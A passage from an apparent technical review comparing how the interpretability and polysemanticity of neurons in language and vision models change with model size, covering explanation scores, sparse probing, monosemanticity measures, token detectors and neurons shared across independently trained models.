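Suppose a neuron fires with strength 10 on one rare feature and with strength 3 on unrelated material that appears five times as often. If an explanation names only the main feature and the simulator applies it perfectly, it accounts for 100 of every 145 units of squared activity. Its explanation score on ordinary text is then about √(100/145), or 0.83. In a larger model, a similar neuron might fire on unrelated material twenty times as often as on its main feature, which would lower the score to √(100/280), or about 0.60. A rater looking only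 at the strongest firings would see the same clean feature in each case and accept both neurons.

Only a lot of weak activity would produce such a drop, and the drop would be smaller under OpenAI's top-and-random scoring. But the stricter rater's results suggest that weak activations matter in real neurons, because giving them more weight halved the share of ordinary neurons that passed.

A yes-or-no judgement also hides gradual change. If a rule explains 95% of a neuron's strongest firings in a small model and 82% in a large one, both neurons pass. About two thirds of the neurons in the ordinary models failed. If one of these went from responding to two features to ten, its explanation score would fall a long way, but the raters' total wouldn't change.

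The people in Anthropic's study also had more to read, typically 20 snippets of several paragraphs, while GPT-4 wrote its explanations from five passages of 64 tokens. If neurons in larger models depend more on distant context, a person might notice a pattern that GPT-4 could not. In that case, which neither study tested, the short passages would partly explain the fall in OpenAI's scores.

The two companies also studied different models. Anthropic's had a context of 8,192 tokens, a mixture of two kinds of attention in every layer, and more books in the training data than GPT-3. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not carry over to other transformers. The groups had trouble with different layers, which suggests that such differences matter. In GPT-2 XL, the best-explained neurons were mostly in the early layers. Anthropic's researchers had made almost no progress on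 the early layers of ordinary models despite a lot of effort, and the first layer was especially hard. If early layers are the hard ones in Anthropic's models, adding later layers would not pull the average down. The difference could also come from the methods, since an explanation can get credit in scoring for capturing part of what a neuron does, whereas a rater needs one rule for nearly all of the strongest firings.

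The groups do agree that a model's design matters. OpenAI found that training models with different activation functions improved explanation scores. In Anthropic's ratings, SoLU and its LayerNorm raised the share of interpretable neurons by 25 percentage points among models of the same size. Because design can have such a large effect, comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another gives only weak evidence about the effect of size.

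### Human tests of vision models

Researchers have tested the effect of size more thoroughly in vision models, with many more human judgements. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel studied 767 units from nine image classifiers with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. More than 1,900 people looked at images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new images activates it more. When the examples were real photographs, people averaged around 80% correct for all nine models, compared with 50% for guessing. People did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, the smallest and nearly a decade old. This resembles the flat trend in Anthropic's ordinary models, though all nine vision models are smaller than the smallest GPT-2. The easy version of the test used only extreme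 images, and accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers drew the new images for two of the models from the 99th percentile of activation, so people who recognised a unit's strongest activations often couldn't predict slightly weaker ones.

A follow-up, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel), replaced the participants with a program that compares images for similarity. The program's scores closely matched the human ones, and the study used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. This is only indirect evidence about larger models, because accuracy is not the same as size. The models differed mostly in the scores of their least interpretable units, and their most interpretable units scored about the same. The average score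 can therefore fall because some units become nearly impossible to interpret, even if others stay as clear as before.

In the follow-up's vision models, interpretability dipped in the first fifth of the layers, then rose steadily and dropped again only in the last tenth. This also weakens the idea that later layers of neural networks are generally harder to explain. Layers that were wide compared with others in the same network also tended to score higher, although width may be correlated with depth or other properties. If language models followed the same pattern, neither extra depth nor extra width would be an obvious reason for scores to fall. But the vision scores only measure whether images look alike, and a visually obvious feature can still be hard to put into words.

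### More recent comparisons

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that applied one neuron-explanation method to several sizes of an ordinary language model family. In one of the two closest studies, Liu and colleagues explained neurons in Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The models come from different families, and the team used only selected layers, so any difference between the models could have several causes besides size.

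*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) compares two sizes of one design, MoE-X, and shows the opposite trend, with the medium-sized model scoring higher than the small one. MoE-X is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits its MLP layers into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote explanations for 1,000 randomly chosen units and scored them using detection scoring. However, MoE-X's designers built it to be interpretable, so it may not behave like an ordinary transformer. They also took the units from layer 8 in the small models and layer 16 in the medium ones, so the difference in scores could reflect depth as well as size.

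## Measures of polysemanticity and what they say about model size

Several teams have compared polysemanticity across model sizes without using written explanations, and their results conflict. Nobody can yet count the features a neuron responds to, so each team used a proxy that is easier to compute, and these proxies differ considerably.

### Sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues found their Go and French neurons with k-sparse probes, which are classifiers that can use at most k neurons in a layer. To look for French neurons, they ran passages in several languages through the model, averaged each neuron's activation over each passage, and trained the probe to separate the French passages from the rest. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron.

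Checking every possible set of k neurons would take far too long, so for the comparison across sizes the researchers narrowed the set in steps. They trained a probe on 256 neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, retrained it on the rest, and repeated this until one neuron was left. A feature lines up with a single neuron if the probe still works with that neuron alone, but may be spread across several if the probe works only with all of them. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each fire on "social security" and on many unrelated things. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample.

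The researchers graded each probe by its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Explanation scoring uses an explanation to predict when a neuron fires, while probing uses the neuron's firing to predict when a feature is present. Suppose a neuron fires on four equally common features. A probe for one of them finds every occurrence, so recall is 1, but only a quarter of the firings are correct, so precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.4. A neuron that fires only on that feature would get an F1 of 1.

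Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 features in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, features became more concentrated in a few neurons as the models grew. The trend was clearest for programming languages and for facts about people, such as their occupation. Features for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, and some of the simplest features of the text were more concentrated in the smallest models.

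The researchers think two processes occur as models grow. One is that larger models learn rarer features, and some features get their own neuron only once a model is big enough. This fits toy models, in which the most important features get dedicated neurons. Small models already represent common features such as parts of speech, so extra size changes little for those. The other process is that some neurons split, as the hexadecimal neuron did in Anthropic's models. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons, so the feature looks less concentrated even though each neuron has become more specific.

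If growing polysemanticity explained OpenAI's falling scores, we would expect the opposite of the average trend. But probing finds the best neuron for a feature, whereas an average explanation score covers neurons of every kind. Pythia-6.9B has about 43 times as many neurons as Pythia-70M, so its best neuron for a programming language could easily be more specific to that language even if its typical neuron were more polysemantic.

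A high F1 score can also hide polysemanticity, because the score depends on what the labelled text contains. If the text in the four-feature example included only one of the four features, precision and F1 would both be 1. Something similar happened with neuron 111, described earlier, and many others like it. They distinguished a phrase such as "prime factors" almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of the two words, but their other meanings showed up only in a wider sample of text.

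Low scores are ambiguous too. If a probe for athletes needs several neurons, the model may be storing the feature in superposition, or it may have a separate neuron for each sport.

### Switching off a French neuron

When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a French neuron, predictions on French text worsened much less in Pythia-6.9B than in Pythia-70M. This doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model's neuron is less dedicated to French.

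However, the effect was 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons. That is roughly what would happen if each neuron's contribution shrank as the number of neurons grew, with no change in how selective they are. The larger model may have several French neurons, so that the others compensate when one is switched off. The test measures how much the model depends on a neuron, which may be very little even if the neuron responds only to French. The match between the two ratios could also be a coincidence, since the effect in each model was measured by switching off a single neuron.

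### A score for unusual activations

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, ran the French test on Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and saw the same shrinking effect. They took this as a hint that monosemanticity declines with size, and hypothesised that the decline is a key reason larger models perform better. If so, suppressing monosemantic neurons during training should improve smaller models. To do this, they needed a measure of monosemanticity that was quick to compute and required no labelled features.

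Their monosemanticity score for an activation z is

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

where z̄ is the average of the neuron's activations on earlier inputs and S² is their variance. An activation three standard deviations from the average therefore scores 9. The reasoning is that a monosemantic neuron should fire strongly but rarely, because any single feature is absent from most inputs.

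Unfortunately, a neuron can fire rarely and still have several meanings. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its average is 10p and its variance is 100p(1 − p), so its score when it fires is

$$\frac{(10 - 10p)^2}{100\,p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This depends only on how often the neuron fires.

| What the neuron responds to | Share of inputs on which it fires | Score when it fires |
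|---|---|---|
| One rare feature | 1% | 99 |
| Four unrelated features, each in 0.25% of inputs | 1% | 99 |
| One common feature | 50% | 1 |

The polysemantic neuron scores as high as the one with a single rare feature, and 99 times as high as the one with a single common feature.

In a follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) checked the score against sparse probing. They used probes to pick out the ten most monosemantic neurons in each model. These neurons scored much higher on inputs with their own feature than on other inputs. They also scored higher than randomly chosen neurons did on the labelled feature that suited those random neurons best. So the score does pick up monosemantic neurons. But random neurons are a weak comparison, because a neuron that responds to several rare features, like the one in the table, may not respond to any of the labelled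 ones.

The team then drew 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each neuron, they found the labelled feature with the highest average score and compared the scores on that feature with the scores on all inputs. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The statistic fell as the models grew, for labels based on natural languages, programming languages and the source of the text. The average score on each neuron's best feature also fell.

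With labels like these, the method can detect some mixing. If a dataset contains nine equally common languages, a neuron that is on only for French scores 8 on French, and its Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 8/9, or 0.89. If the neuron is also on for German, the score drops to 3.5 and the statistic to 7/9, or 0.78. The decline in Pythia could therefore reflect more mixing.

It could also mean that a smaller share of neurons has anything to do with the labels. A model with 43 times as many neurons probably doesn't use 43 times as many to tell nine languages apart. A random sample of its neurons would then include more that specialise in something else, and these would lower the average even if they were monosemantic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of labelled data strongly influences the results, and that researchers haven't agreed on how to define such datasets.

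They also found that in larger models, more of the highest-scoring activations occur on inputs outside the neuron's best feature. This measures mixing more directly, but it has the same weakness, because a neuron that fires only on question marks would have many of its activations outside any one language.

### Does less monosemanticity improve performance?

Performance improves with size, so anything else that changes with size will be correlated with performance. The claim that fewer monosemantic neurons cause the improvement needs stronger evidence than a correlation. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three Pythia models for a tenth of the usual number of steps while penalising high monosemanticity scores in the two middle layers. Accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks was about 2% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary training.

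Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, disputed the claim after the first of the two papers. They argued that monosemanticity has no consistent relationship with model size, using a measure that Gurnee and colleagues had proposed. It multiplies the length of a neuron's input weight vector by its offset, the b in the MLP formula. In an idealised layer that packs n features into two dimensions, this product is

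$$b\,\lVert w \rVert = \frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{\cos(2\pi/n) - 1}$$

which is −1 for six features and about −6.5 for twelve. A more negative product therefore suggests more superposition.

By this measure, Pythia-410M is more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B is less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. The two largest versions of GPT-2 are more monosemantic than GPT-2 Medium, but GPT-Neo 2.7B, which is larger still, is less monosemantic than all three. Yan and colleagues add that comparisons between models may be unreliable because of differences in training. This is a good reason to discount the GPT-Neo result, but a weaker reason to discount the Pythia results, because the Pythia models were all trained on the same data.

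They preferred to study changes within a single model. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor answers that people prefer, raised the measure in the earlier layers of GPT-2. For Llama models, which have no offsets, they instead used dissimilarity between the activations for different inputs as a sign of monosemanticity. Adding a penalty for similar activations to preference training improved the results of two Llama 2 models on a toxicity test by 12 and 13 percentage points.

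One team thus got better models by suppressing what it calls monosemanticity, and the other by encouraging it. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the teams measured different things and trained their models for different purposes. But they make it hard to believe that less monosemanticity generally causes better performance. Yan and colleagues did not compute the monosemanticity score itself, so their reply doesn't show whether that score falls with size in other model families as it does in Pythia.

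### How often neurons fire

Meta's OPT models use ReLU, so each activation is either positive or exactly zero, and there is no need to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as firing. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded only whether each neuron was on or off in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

Many neurons never fired in a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, court documents and computer code. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were "dead" in this sense. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons fired less often. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Some of them may respond only to something very rare. A neuron that fires on one token in 100 million has about an 82% chance of never firing in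 a sample of 20 million.

For the other neurons in the first half, Voita and colleagues also counted how many different tokens it took to account for 95% of each neuron's activations. The number was smaller in larger models, and in the largest models one to five tokens were enough for a substantial share of neurons. Some of these neurons were token detectors, which fire almost every time one of their tokens appears and almost never otherwise. One detects "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". The team found the same trend for sequences of two and three tokens, with an even bigger gap between small and large models.

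Token detectors would barely affect an average explanation score, even though they ought to be among the easiest neurons to explain and are more common in larger models. The 66-billion-parameter model has only 5,351 of them among roughly 2.4 million neurons, or about 0.2%.

The three researchers suggest that early layers mostly handle simple patterns such as words. These are limited in number, so a model with more neurons can give more of them a neuron each. Later layers handle finer shades of meaning, which are too numerous to have a neuron each. If this is right, larger models could have cleaner neurons in their early layers but not in their later ones, though the researchers did not test what the later neurons respond to.

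In the early layers of Pythia, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that fire on unrelated phrases, and the weights suggest that the first quarter of the layers uses much more superposition than the rest. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a layer can contain some dedicated neurons and many mixed ones. Pythia and OPT also use different activation functions, and the largest Pythia model in the study was about a tenth the size of the largest OPT model.

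The OPT results are also hard to reconcile with the falling monosemanticity score in Pythia. For a neuron that is either on or off, firing less often raises the score, so we would expect larger OPT models to score higher, at least in their early layers. The discrepancy could be a real difference between the two model families, or it could come from the labelled inputs that Wang and colleagues used.

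The OPT model with 350 million parameters does not fit the trend. It has no dead neurons, and its neurons are not tied to small sets of tokens. It applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP module, while the other models apply it before. This choice apparently affected its neurons more than a large difference in size would.

Smaller OPT models also have neurons that respond to a token's position in the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each fire at regularly spaced ranges of positions, and together they cover all 2,048 positions. Each neuron follows one simple rule but would look extremely polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more do not have these repeating patterns. A measure based only on the content of the text could therefore overstate polysemanticity in small models and understate any increase with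 size.

### Words with several senses

Another source of error is polysemy, where one word has several senses. If a neuron fires on "bank" in sentences about lenders and about rivers, a researcher who sorts inputs by meaning will call it polysemantic, even though it may respond only to the word itself.

To find out how much this matters, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, collected sentences for 407 nouns and verbs, each used in two clearly different senses. They paired the sentences so that the target words had the same form or different forms, and the same meaning or different meanings. For each pair, they measured how similar the MLP activations were at the target words. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

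| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Different word | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In this example, sharing a word adds 0.30 to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds only 0.10. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise such results in a lexical contribution ratio. They subtract the similarity for a different word with the same meaning from that for the same word with a different meaning, then divide by the full range:

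$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{0.50 - 0.30}{0.60 - 0.20} = 0.5$$

A ratio of 0 means form and meaning contribute equally, and 1 means only form contributes. If the two contributions add up, as they nearly did in the real data, the share due to form is (1 + R_lex)/2, which is 75% in the example.

In all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar when two inputs shared a word than when they shared a meaning. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the share of similarity due to word form fell from about 87% to 65%.

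Ait Hou and Hwa then applied standard polysemanticity scores to their sentences. Among the neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. This figure applies only to ambiguous words, so it does not estimate how much of all measured polysemanticity is spurious. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores for GPT-2, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider this a conservative estimate because they corrected for only the 50 clearest word-form neurons per word.

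A neuron that fires on "bank" in every sense resembles a token detector in OPT. The explanation "the word 'bank'" would predict its activations well, so this kind of polysemanticity should not lower explanation scores. A measure that counts it could therefore rise or fall with model size without a matching change in the scores.

There is little sign that the problem changes with model size. A rough average over the layers that Ait Hou and Hwa list gives a ratio of 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2, 0.46 for Pythia-12B and 0.42 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They report 0.45 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Confusing senses with features probably inflates measures of polysemanticity by a similar amount in small and large models, but Ait Hou and Hwa tested the correction only on GPT-2.

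### Comparing the measures

The studies reach different conclusions about size partly because they examined different neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the best neuron for each feature, Wang and colleagues drew neurons at random, and the clearest trends in OPT are in the early layers. Larger models could have more neurons with one very clear meaning even if their average neuron is more mixed. Dravid and colleagues predict a split like this, with neurons that recur across independently trained models becoming more selective with size than the rest. The monosemanticity score is the only measure here that tracks random neurons across a whole model family, so it is the closest match to an average explanation score. It falls with size, but it is also the measure with which it is easiest to mistake rare activation for a single meaning.

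| Measure | Models | Direction with size | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | Features more concentrated on average, with many exceptions | Finds the best neuron, not the typical one |
| Switching off a French neuron | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | Smaller effect | Measures dependence on the neuron, not selectivity |
| Monosemanticity score | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | Less monosemantic | Measures how unusual an activation is, and depends on a few labelled features |
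| Input weights times offset | Pythia, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo | No consistent direction | Relies on an idealised layer |
| Firing frequency and token detectors | OPT, 125 million to 66 billion | Rarer firing and more token detectors in early layers | Rare firing does not imply one meaning |
| Similarity due to word form | Nine models, 110 million to 70 billion | No clear direction | Covers only ambiguous words and mixes model families |

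## Neurons that recur across models become cleaner while the rest do not

Dravid and colleagues tested their prediction that model size affects two groups of neurons differently. One group is shared neurons, whose activity closely matches that of a neuron in an independently trained model. In larger models, shared neurons appear more selective but make up a smaller fraction of all neurons, while the other neurons show no such improvement. An average over all neurons mostly reflects these other neurons and could hide the change in shared ones.

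### Finding the same neuron in two models

Dravid and colleagues call neurons shared across models "Rosetta neurons". Their paper *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) matched units in an image generator with units in other vision models.

To compare two language models, the team ran the same 10 million or so tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, through both. They then calculated the correlation between the activity of every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. The explanation score uses the same formula to correlate a neuron's activity with the simulator's predictions.

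Model families split text into tokens differently, so their activations don't line up. If one model splits "notebook" into "note" and "book" and another splits it into "not" and "ebook", they share only the boundaries at the start and end of the word. So the team averaged each neuron's activations between shared boundaries, which here gives one value for the whole word.

Two neurons match only if each is the other's closest counterpart. Suppose neuron 5 in model A correlates most strongly with neuron 9 in model B, at 0.6. If neuron 9 correlates at 0.8 with neuron 7 in model A, neurons 5 and 9 do not match. The rule sets no minimum correlation, and each neuron has at most one match.

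### Shared neurons increase more slowly than neurons overall

The team paired models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, with up to about 30 billion parameters. For a stricter test, they counted only neurons shared by three families. They also used 50,000 generated images to match image generators with other vision models of up to 5 billion parameters.

In both language and vision, the number of shared neurons R followed a power law in N, the average number of neurons in the matched models:

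$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If it were 1, shared neurons would stay a constant fraction of the total. With an exponent of 0.6, a fiftyfold increase in neurons, roughly the range across the language models, multiplies the number of shared neurons by 50^0.6, or about 10.5. Their share of the total then falls to 10.5/50, or about a fifth, of what it was.

| Exponent | Growth in shared neurons when N grows fiftyfold | New share as a fraction of the old |
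|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1-fold | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10.5-fold | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5-fold | 31% |

The power laws fit the data closely (R² around 0.99), but each of the five language curves has only three to six points. One of those points is the 350-million-parameter OPT model, whose neurons behave differently from those in other OPT models. The evidence is therefore stronger for a falling share than for an exact power law.

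Two controls make it unlikely that the count grew by chance just because larger models offer more candidates for a match. Untrained networks produced very few matches, with no trend with model size. The second control shuffled the text positions for one model in each pair. This keeps each neuron's overall range of activity the same, but the two models' activations no longer refer to the same text. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no systematic growth.

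The DINOv3 family of vision models did not follow the trend. Its training pushes some internal representations to keep statistics from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how its neurons organise features. If so, the pattern depends on a model's training as well as its size.

The share of matches can fall without more neurons being mixed. If a large model has three near-identical neurons for the same word and its partner has one, only one of the three can match. The other two would count as unshared even if they were monosemantic. Neurons that split into more specific ones could cause the same problem if two models split them differently. With a looser rule that accepts any pair in which each neuron is among the other's k closest counterparts, the team found more matches, but the exponents stayed below 1. This makes duplicates less likely to explain the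 whole trend but doesn't rule them out.

### A theory of which features get clean neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law by treating clean neurons as a limited resource. Their theory builds on earlier work about capacity. In the toy model of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), training gave many features either a full dimension or no capacity. Features shared dimensions only when a little more capacity would have reduced the error equally for each.

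Suppose a network has N neurons and more than N features, and a feature's importance is how much it helps the network's predictions. Suppose also that the rth most important feature has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. If β is 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

Each feature also has an isolation score, s_r, measured on the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly. The score is the variance in that neuron's activity that comes from the feature, divided by the variance that comes from everything else. A feature that accounts for 80% of the variance has a score of 4, and one that accounts for 20% has a score of 0.25.

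The benefit of isolating a feature is its importance times log(1 + s_r). The logarithm comes from the standard result that a reading with signal-to-noise ratio s reduces uncertainty about a normally distributed quantity by ½ log(1 + s). The same increase in s therefore helps much more when a neuron is very noisy than when it is already clean. Raising s from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.09.

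The total amount of isolation has a limit proportional to N. Dravid and colleagues assume that the average neuron has a bounded variance and that every neuron has a minimum amount of noise. Together, these assumptions limit how much the isolation scores can add up to. The network's problem is then

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

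where κ is a constant. At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. Otherwise, moving some from one feature to another would increase the total benefit. The value of a little more isolation is the derivative of the benefit, so

$$\frac{r^{-\beta}}{1+s_r} = \lambda$$

for some constant λ. Call the rank at which isolation reaches zero r₀. Setting s_r to zero there gives λ = r₀^(−β), and substituting this back gives

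$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0$$

Features beyond r₀ have no isolation. To find r₀, treat rank as continuous and add up the isolation that the network has spent:

$$\int_1^{r_0} \left(r_0^{\beta}\,r^{-\beta} - 1\right) dr = \frac{r_0^{\beta} - \beta r_0}{\beta - 1} + 1 = \kappa N$$

For large networks, the r₀^β term dominates, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). Suppose a feature produces a shared neuron if its isolation is at least some threshold τ. Solving s_r = τ gives a rank of r₀(1 + τ)^(−1/β), which is a fixed fraction of r₀. The number of shared neurons therefore also grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than N. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67.

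The arithmetic is simplest when β = 2 and κ = 1, because the budget equation becomes (r₀ − 1)² = N. With a threshold of 3, the theory gives these values:

| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rank r₀ | 101 | 1,001 |
| Features above the threshold | about 50 | about 500 |
| Isolation of feature 10 | 101 | 10,019 |
| Isolation of feature 50 | 3.1 | 400 |
| Isolation of feature 300 | 0 | 10.1 |
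| Isolation of feature 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

When a network has a hundred times as many neurons, ten times as many features get a clean neuron, and the neurons for features that already had one become much cleaner. The average isolation of features above the threshold rises from about 200 to about 2,000, while the isolation left for other features falls from about 0.005 per remaining neuron to about 0.0005. Dravid and colleagues call this growing gap the neuron polarization effect.

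The theory also explains why clean neurons should match across models. If the most dedicated neurons in two models both have isolation s, and the rest of their activity is unrelated, their correlation is s/(1 + s). This is 0.75 when s is 3 and 0.2 when s is 0.25. Two models may mix minor features in many different ways, so their mixed neurons are unlikely to match.

### What the theory assumes

The most important assumption is that features always outnumber neurons, however large the model gets, so some features always remain mixed. If the example had only 1,000 features, the cutoff would reach the last of them at about a million neurons, and a larger network could isolate every feature. The theory can't be used as evidence that large models still have a mixed majority, because it assumes an unlimited number of features.

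The derivation also requires that importance follow a power law and that independently trained models have roughly the same features in the same order. The second requirement is plausible for models trained on similar text, but Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 were not trained on identical data. The derivation also assumes that features are uncorrelated and normally distributed, whereas many features of language are rare and tend to occur together. Finally, it counts only the information in single neurons. A real network can combine several mixed neurons, like the three that together identify "social security", so it may need clean neurons less than the theory suggests.

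Dravid and colleagues did not derive the allocation from how training works, which they leave to future work. They simulated pairs of networks with the isolation scores that the theory predicts, and their matching method recovered the expected exponents. Because the pattern was built into the simulation, this shows only that the method can detect it. The observed exponents are also a weak test of the theory, since any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some β above 1. The prediction that the two groups of neurons diverge is more informative.

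### Are shared neurons really cleaner?

For language models, the team measured a neuron's selectivity from its output weights. They computed the similarity between these weights and the vector the model uses to predict each token, which shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is zero for a normal distribution and high when a few values are extreme. A high value therefore means the neuron strongly affects a small set of tokens.

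In Pythia, the average for shared neurons rose with model size, while the average for the others fell slightly and stayed near zero. The two averages diverged similarly in OPT and Qwen2.5.

A neuron can have high kurtosis and still be polysemantic. If a neuron is equally aligned with 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 and with no others, its excess kurtosis is about 995, whether the 50 tokens are all names of months and days or half of them are unrelated programming terms.

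*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) provides some independent support for the measure, finding that it clearly picked out known "concept vectors" in two 7-billion-parameter models. However, these vectors are considered monosemantic because of the pattern of tokens they promote, so the finding does not show that the neurons respond to only one kind of input.

Low kurtosis is also hard to interpret, because many neurons write information for later layers to use and have little direct effect on the next token. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that neurons with clear effects on particular tokens become common only after about the middle of the network. An earlier neuron could respond to one clear feature and still have a kurtosis near zero. An explanation score depends only on the inputs that make a neuron fire.

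For vision models, Dravid and colleagues used an input-based measure of monosemanticity. They showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activate a neuron, with heat maps of where it fires, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. At each model size, they tested five sets of 100 shared neurons and five sets of 100 others. As model size increased, the proportion judged monosemantic rose for shared neurons and fell for the rest in OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators.

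GPT-5.4's judgements have some predictive value. Given ten new images, five of which strongly activate the neuron, it classified 79% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But the judgements have the same weakness as Anthropic's human ratings, since they cover only the strongest activations. When the team varied the number of images from 2 to 50, GPT-5.4 labelled fewer neurons monosemantic as it was shown more images. The gap between shared neurons and the others stayed about the same, so the comparison is more reliable than the percentages of neurons labelled monosemantic.

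### Code, mathematics and a JavaScript neuron

According to the theory, a larger model should have clean neurons for less important features, including those that matter only in specialised text. To test this, the team sorted the 20 passages that most activate each shared neuron in Pythia by type, then divided each type's share of these passages by its share of the text overall. Code makes up 12% of the text, so if 24% of the passages were code, the ratio would be 2.

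The ratios for code and mathematics rose with model size, while those for general prose and conversation fell. Random samples of 1,000 unshared neurons showed no such shift. More exposure to code can't explain the result, because all the Pythia models had the same training data. Qwen2.5 showed a similar shift. The mathematics category, though, contains only a single dataset of mathematics problems, and research papers count as scientific text.

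The team also used a shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript to search a collection of code in six programming languages. They ranked each function by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked functions until the total amount of text matched the amount of JavaScript in the collection. They did the same with an unshared neuron from the same layer whose top passages also looked like JavaScript.

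| Selection method | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unshared neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Shared neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The last column shows GPT-2 XL's perplexity on JavaScript after further training on the selected code. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and it was 6.73 before this training. Selecting code with the shared neuron worked almost as well as using the true labels. The unshared neuron also picked up PHP and other web code, which may be why it still helped more than random selection.

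The contrast is striking because someone reading only the top passages might have explained both neurons the same way. But it involves only two neurons, and the team chose the shared one because it had the strongest average response among those labelled as JavaScript. The collection also contains only code, so the test would not detect whether the neuron fires on something unrelated in ordinary prose.

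### Neurons shared between random seeds

Two models from different families differ in data, design and training. Gurnee and colleagues removed most of these differences by comparing five versions of the same GPT-2 model, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They measured correlations over 100 million tokens. To check that individual neurons matter, they also computed how well each neuron matched the axes of a randomly rotated layer, and subtracted this from its best correlation with a real neuron:

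$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here ρ is the correlation with neuron j in comparison model m, ρ̄ is the same quantity after rotation, and M is the number of comparison models. A neuron counted as shared if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) met this threshold.

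Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons to expect shared neurons to be monosemantic. First, important features are more likely to get their own neuron, and the same features should be important in models trained on the same data. Second, a random mixture of features is unlikely to occur twice. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four features from 1,000, so two neurons that each mix four at random will almost never match. This second argument is weaker if training tends to group certain features together, since the same mixture could then recur.

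The shared neurons had many of the expected properties. They were usually inactive but occasionally fired very strongly, while the inputs to other neurons' activation functions were roughly normally distributed. Many shared neurons had simple interpretations, such as responding to a particular word, a plural or a medical context. For 18 of the 26 letters, a shared neuron fired most strongly on the letter itself and more weakly on tokens that start with it. This evidence comes from what makes neurons fire, so it partly fills the gap left by the kurtosis measure, though only for small models.

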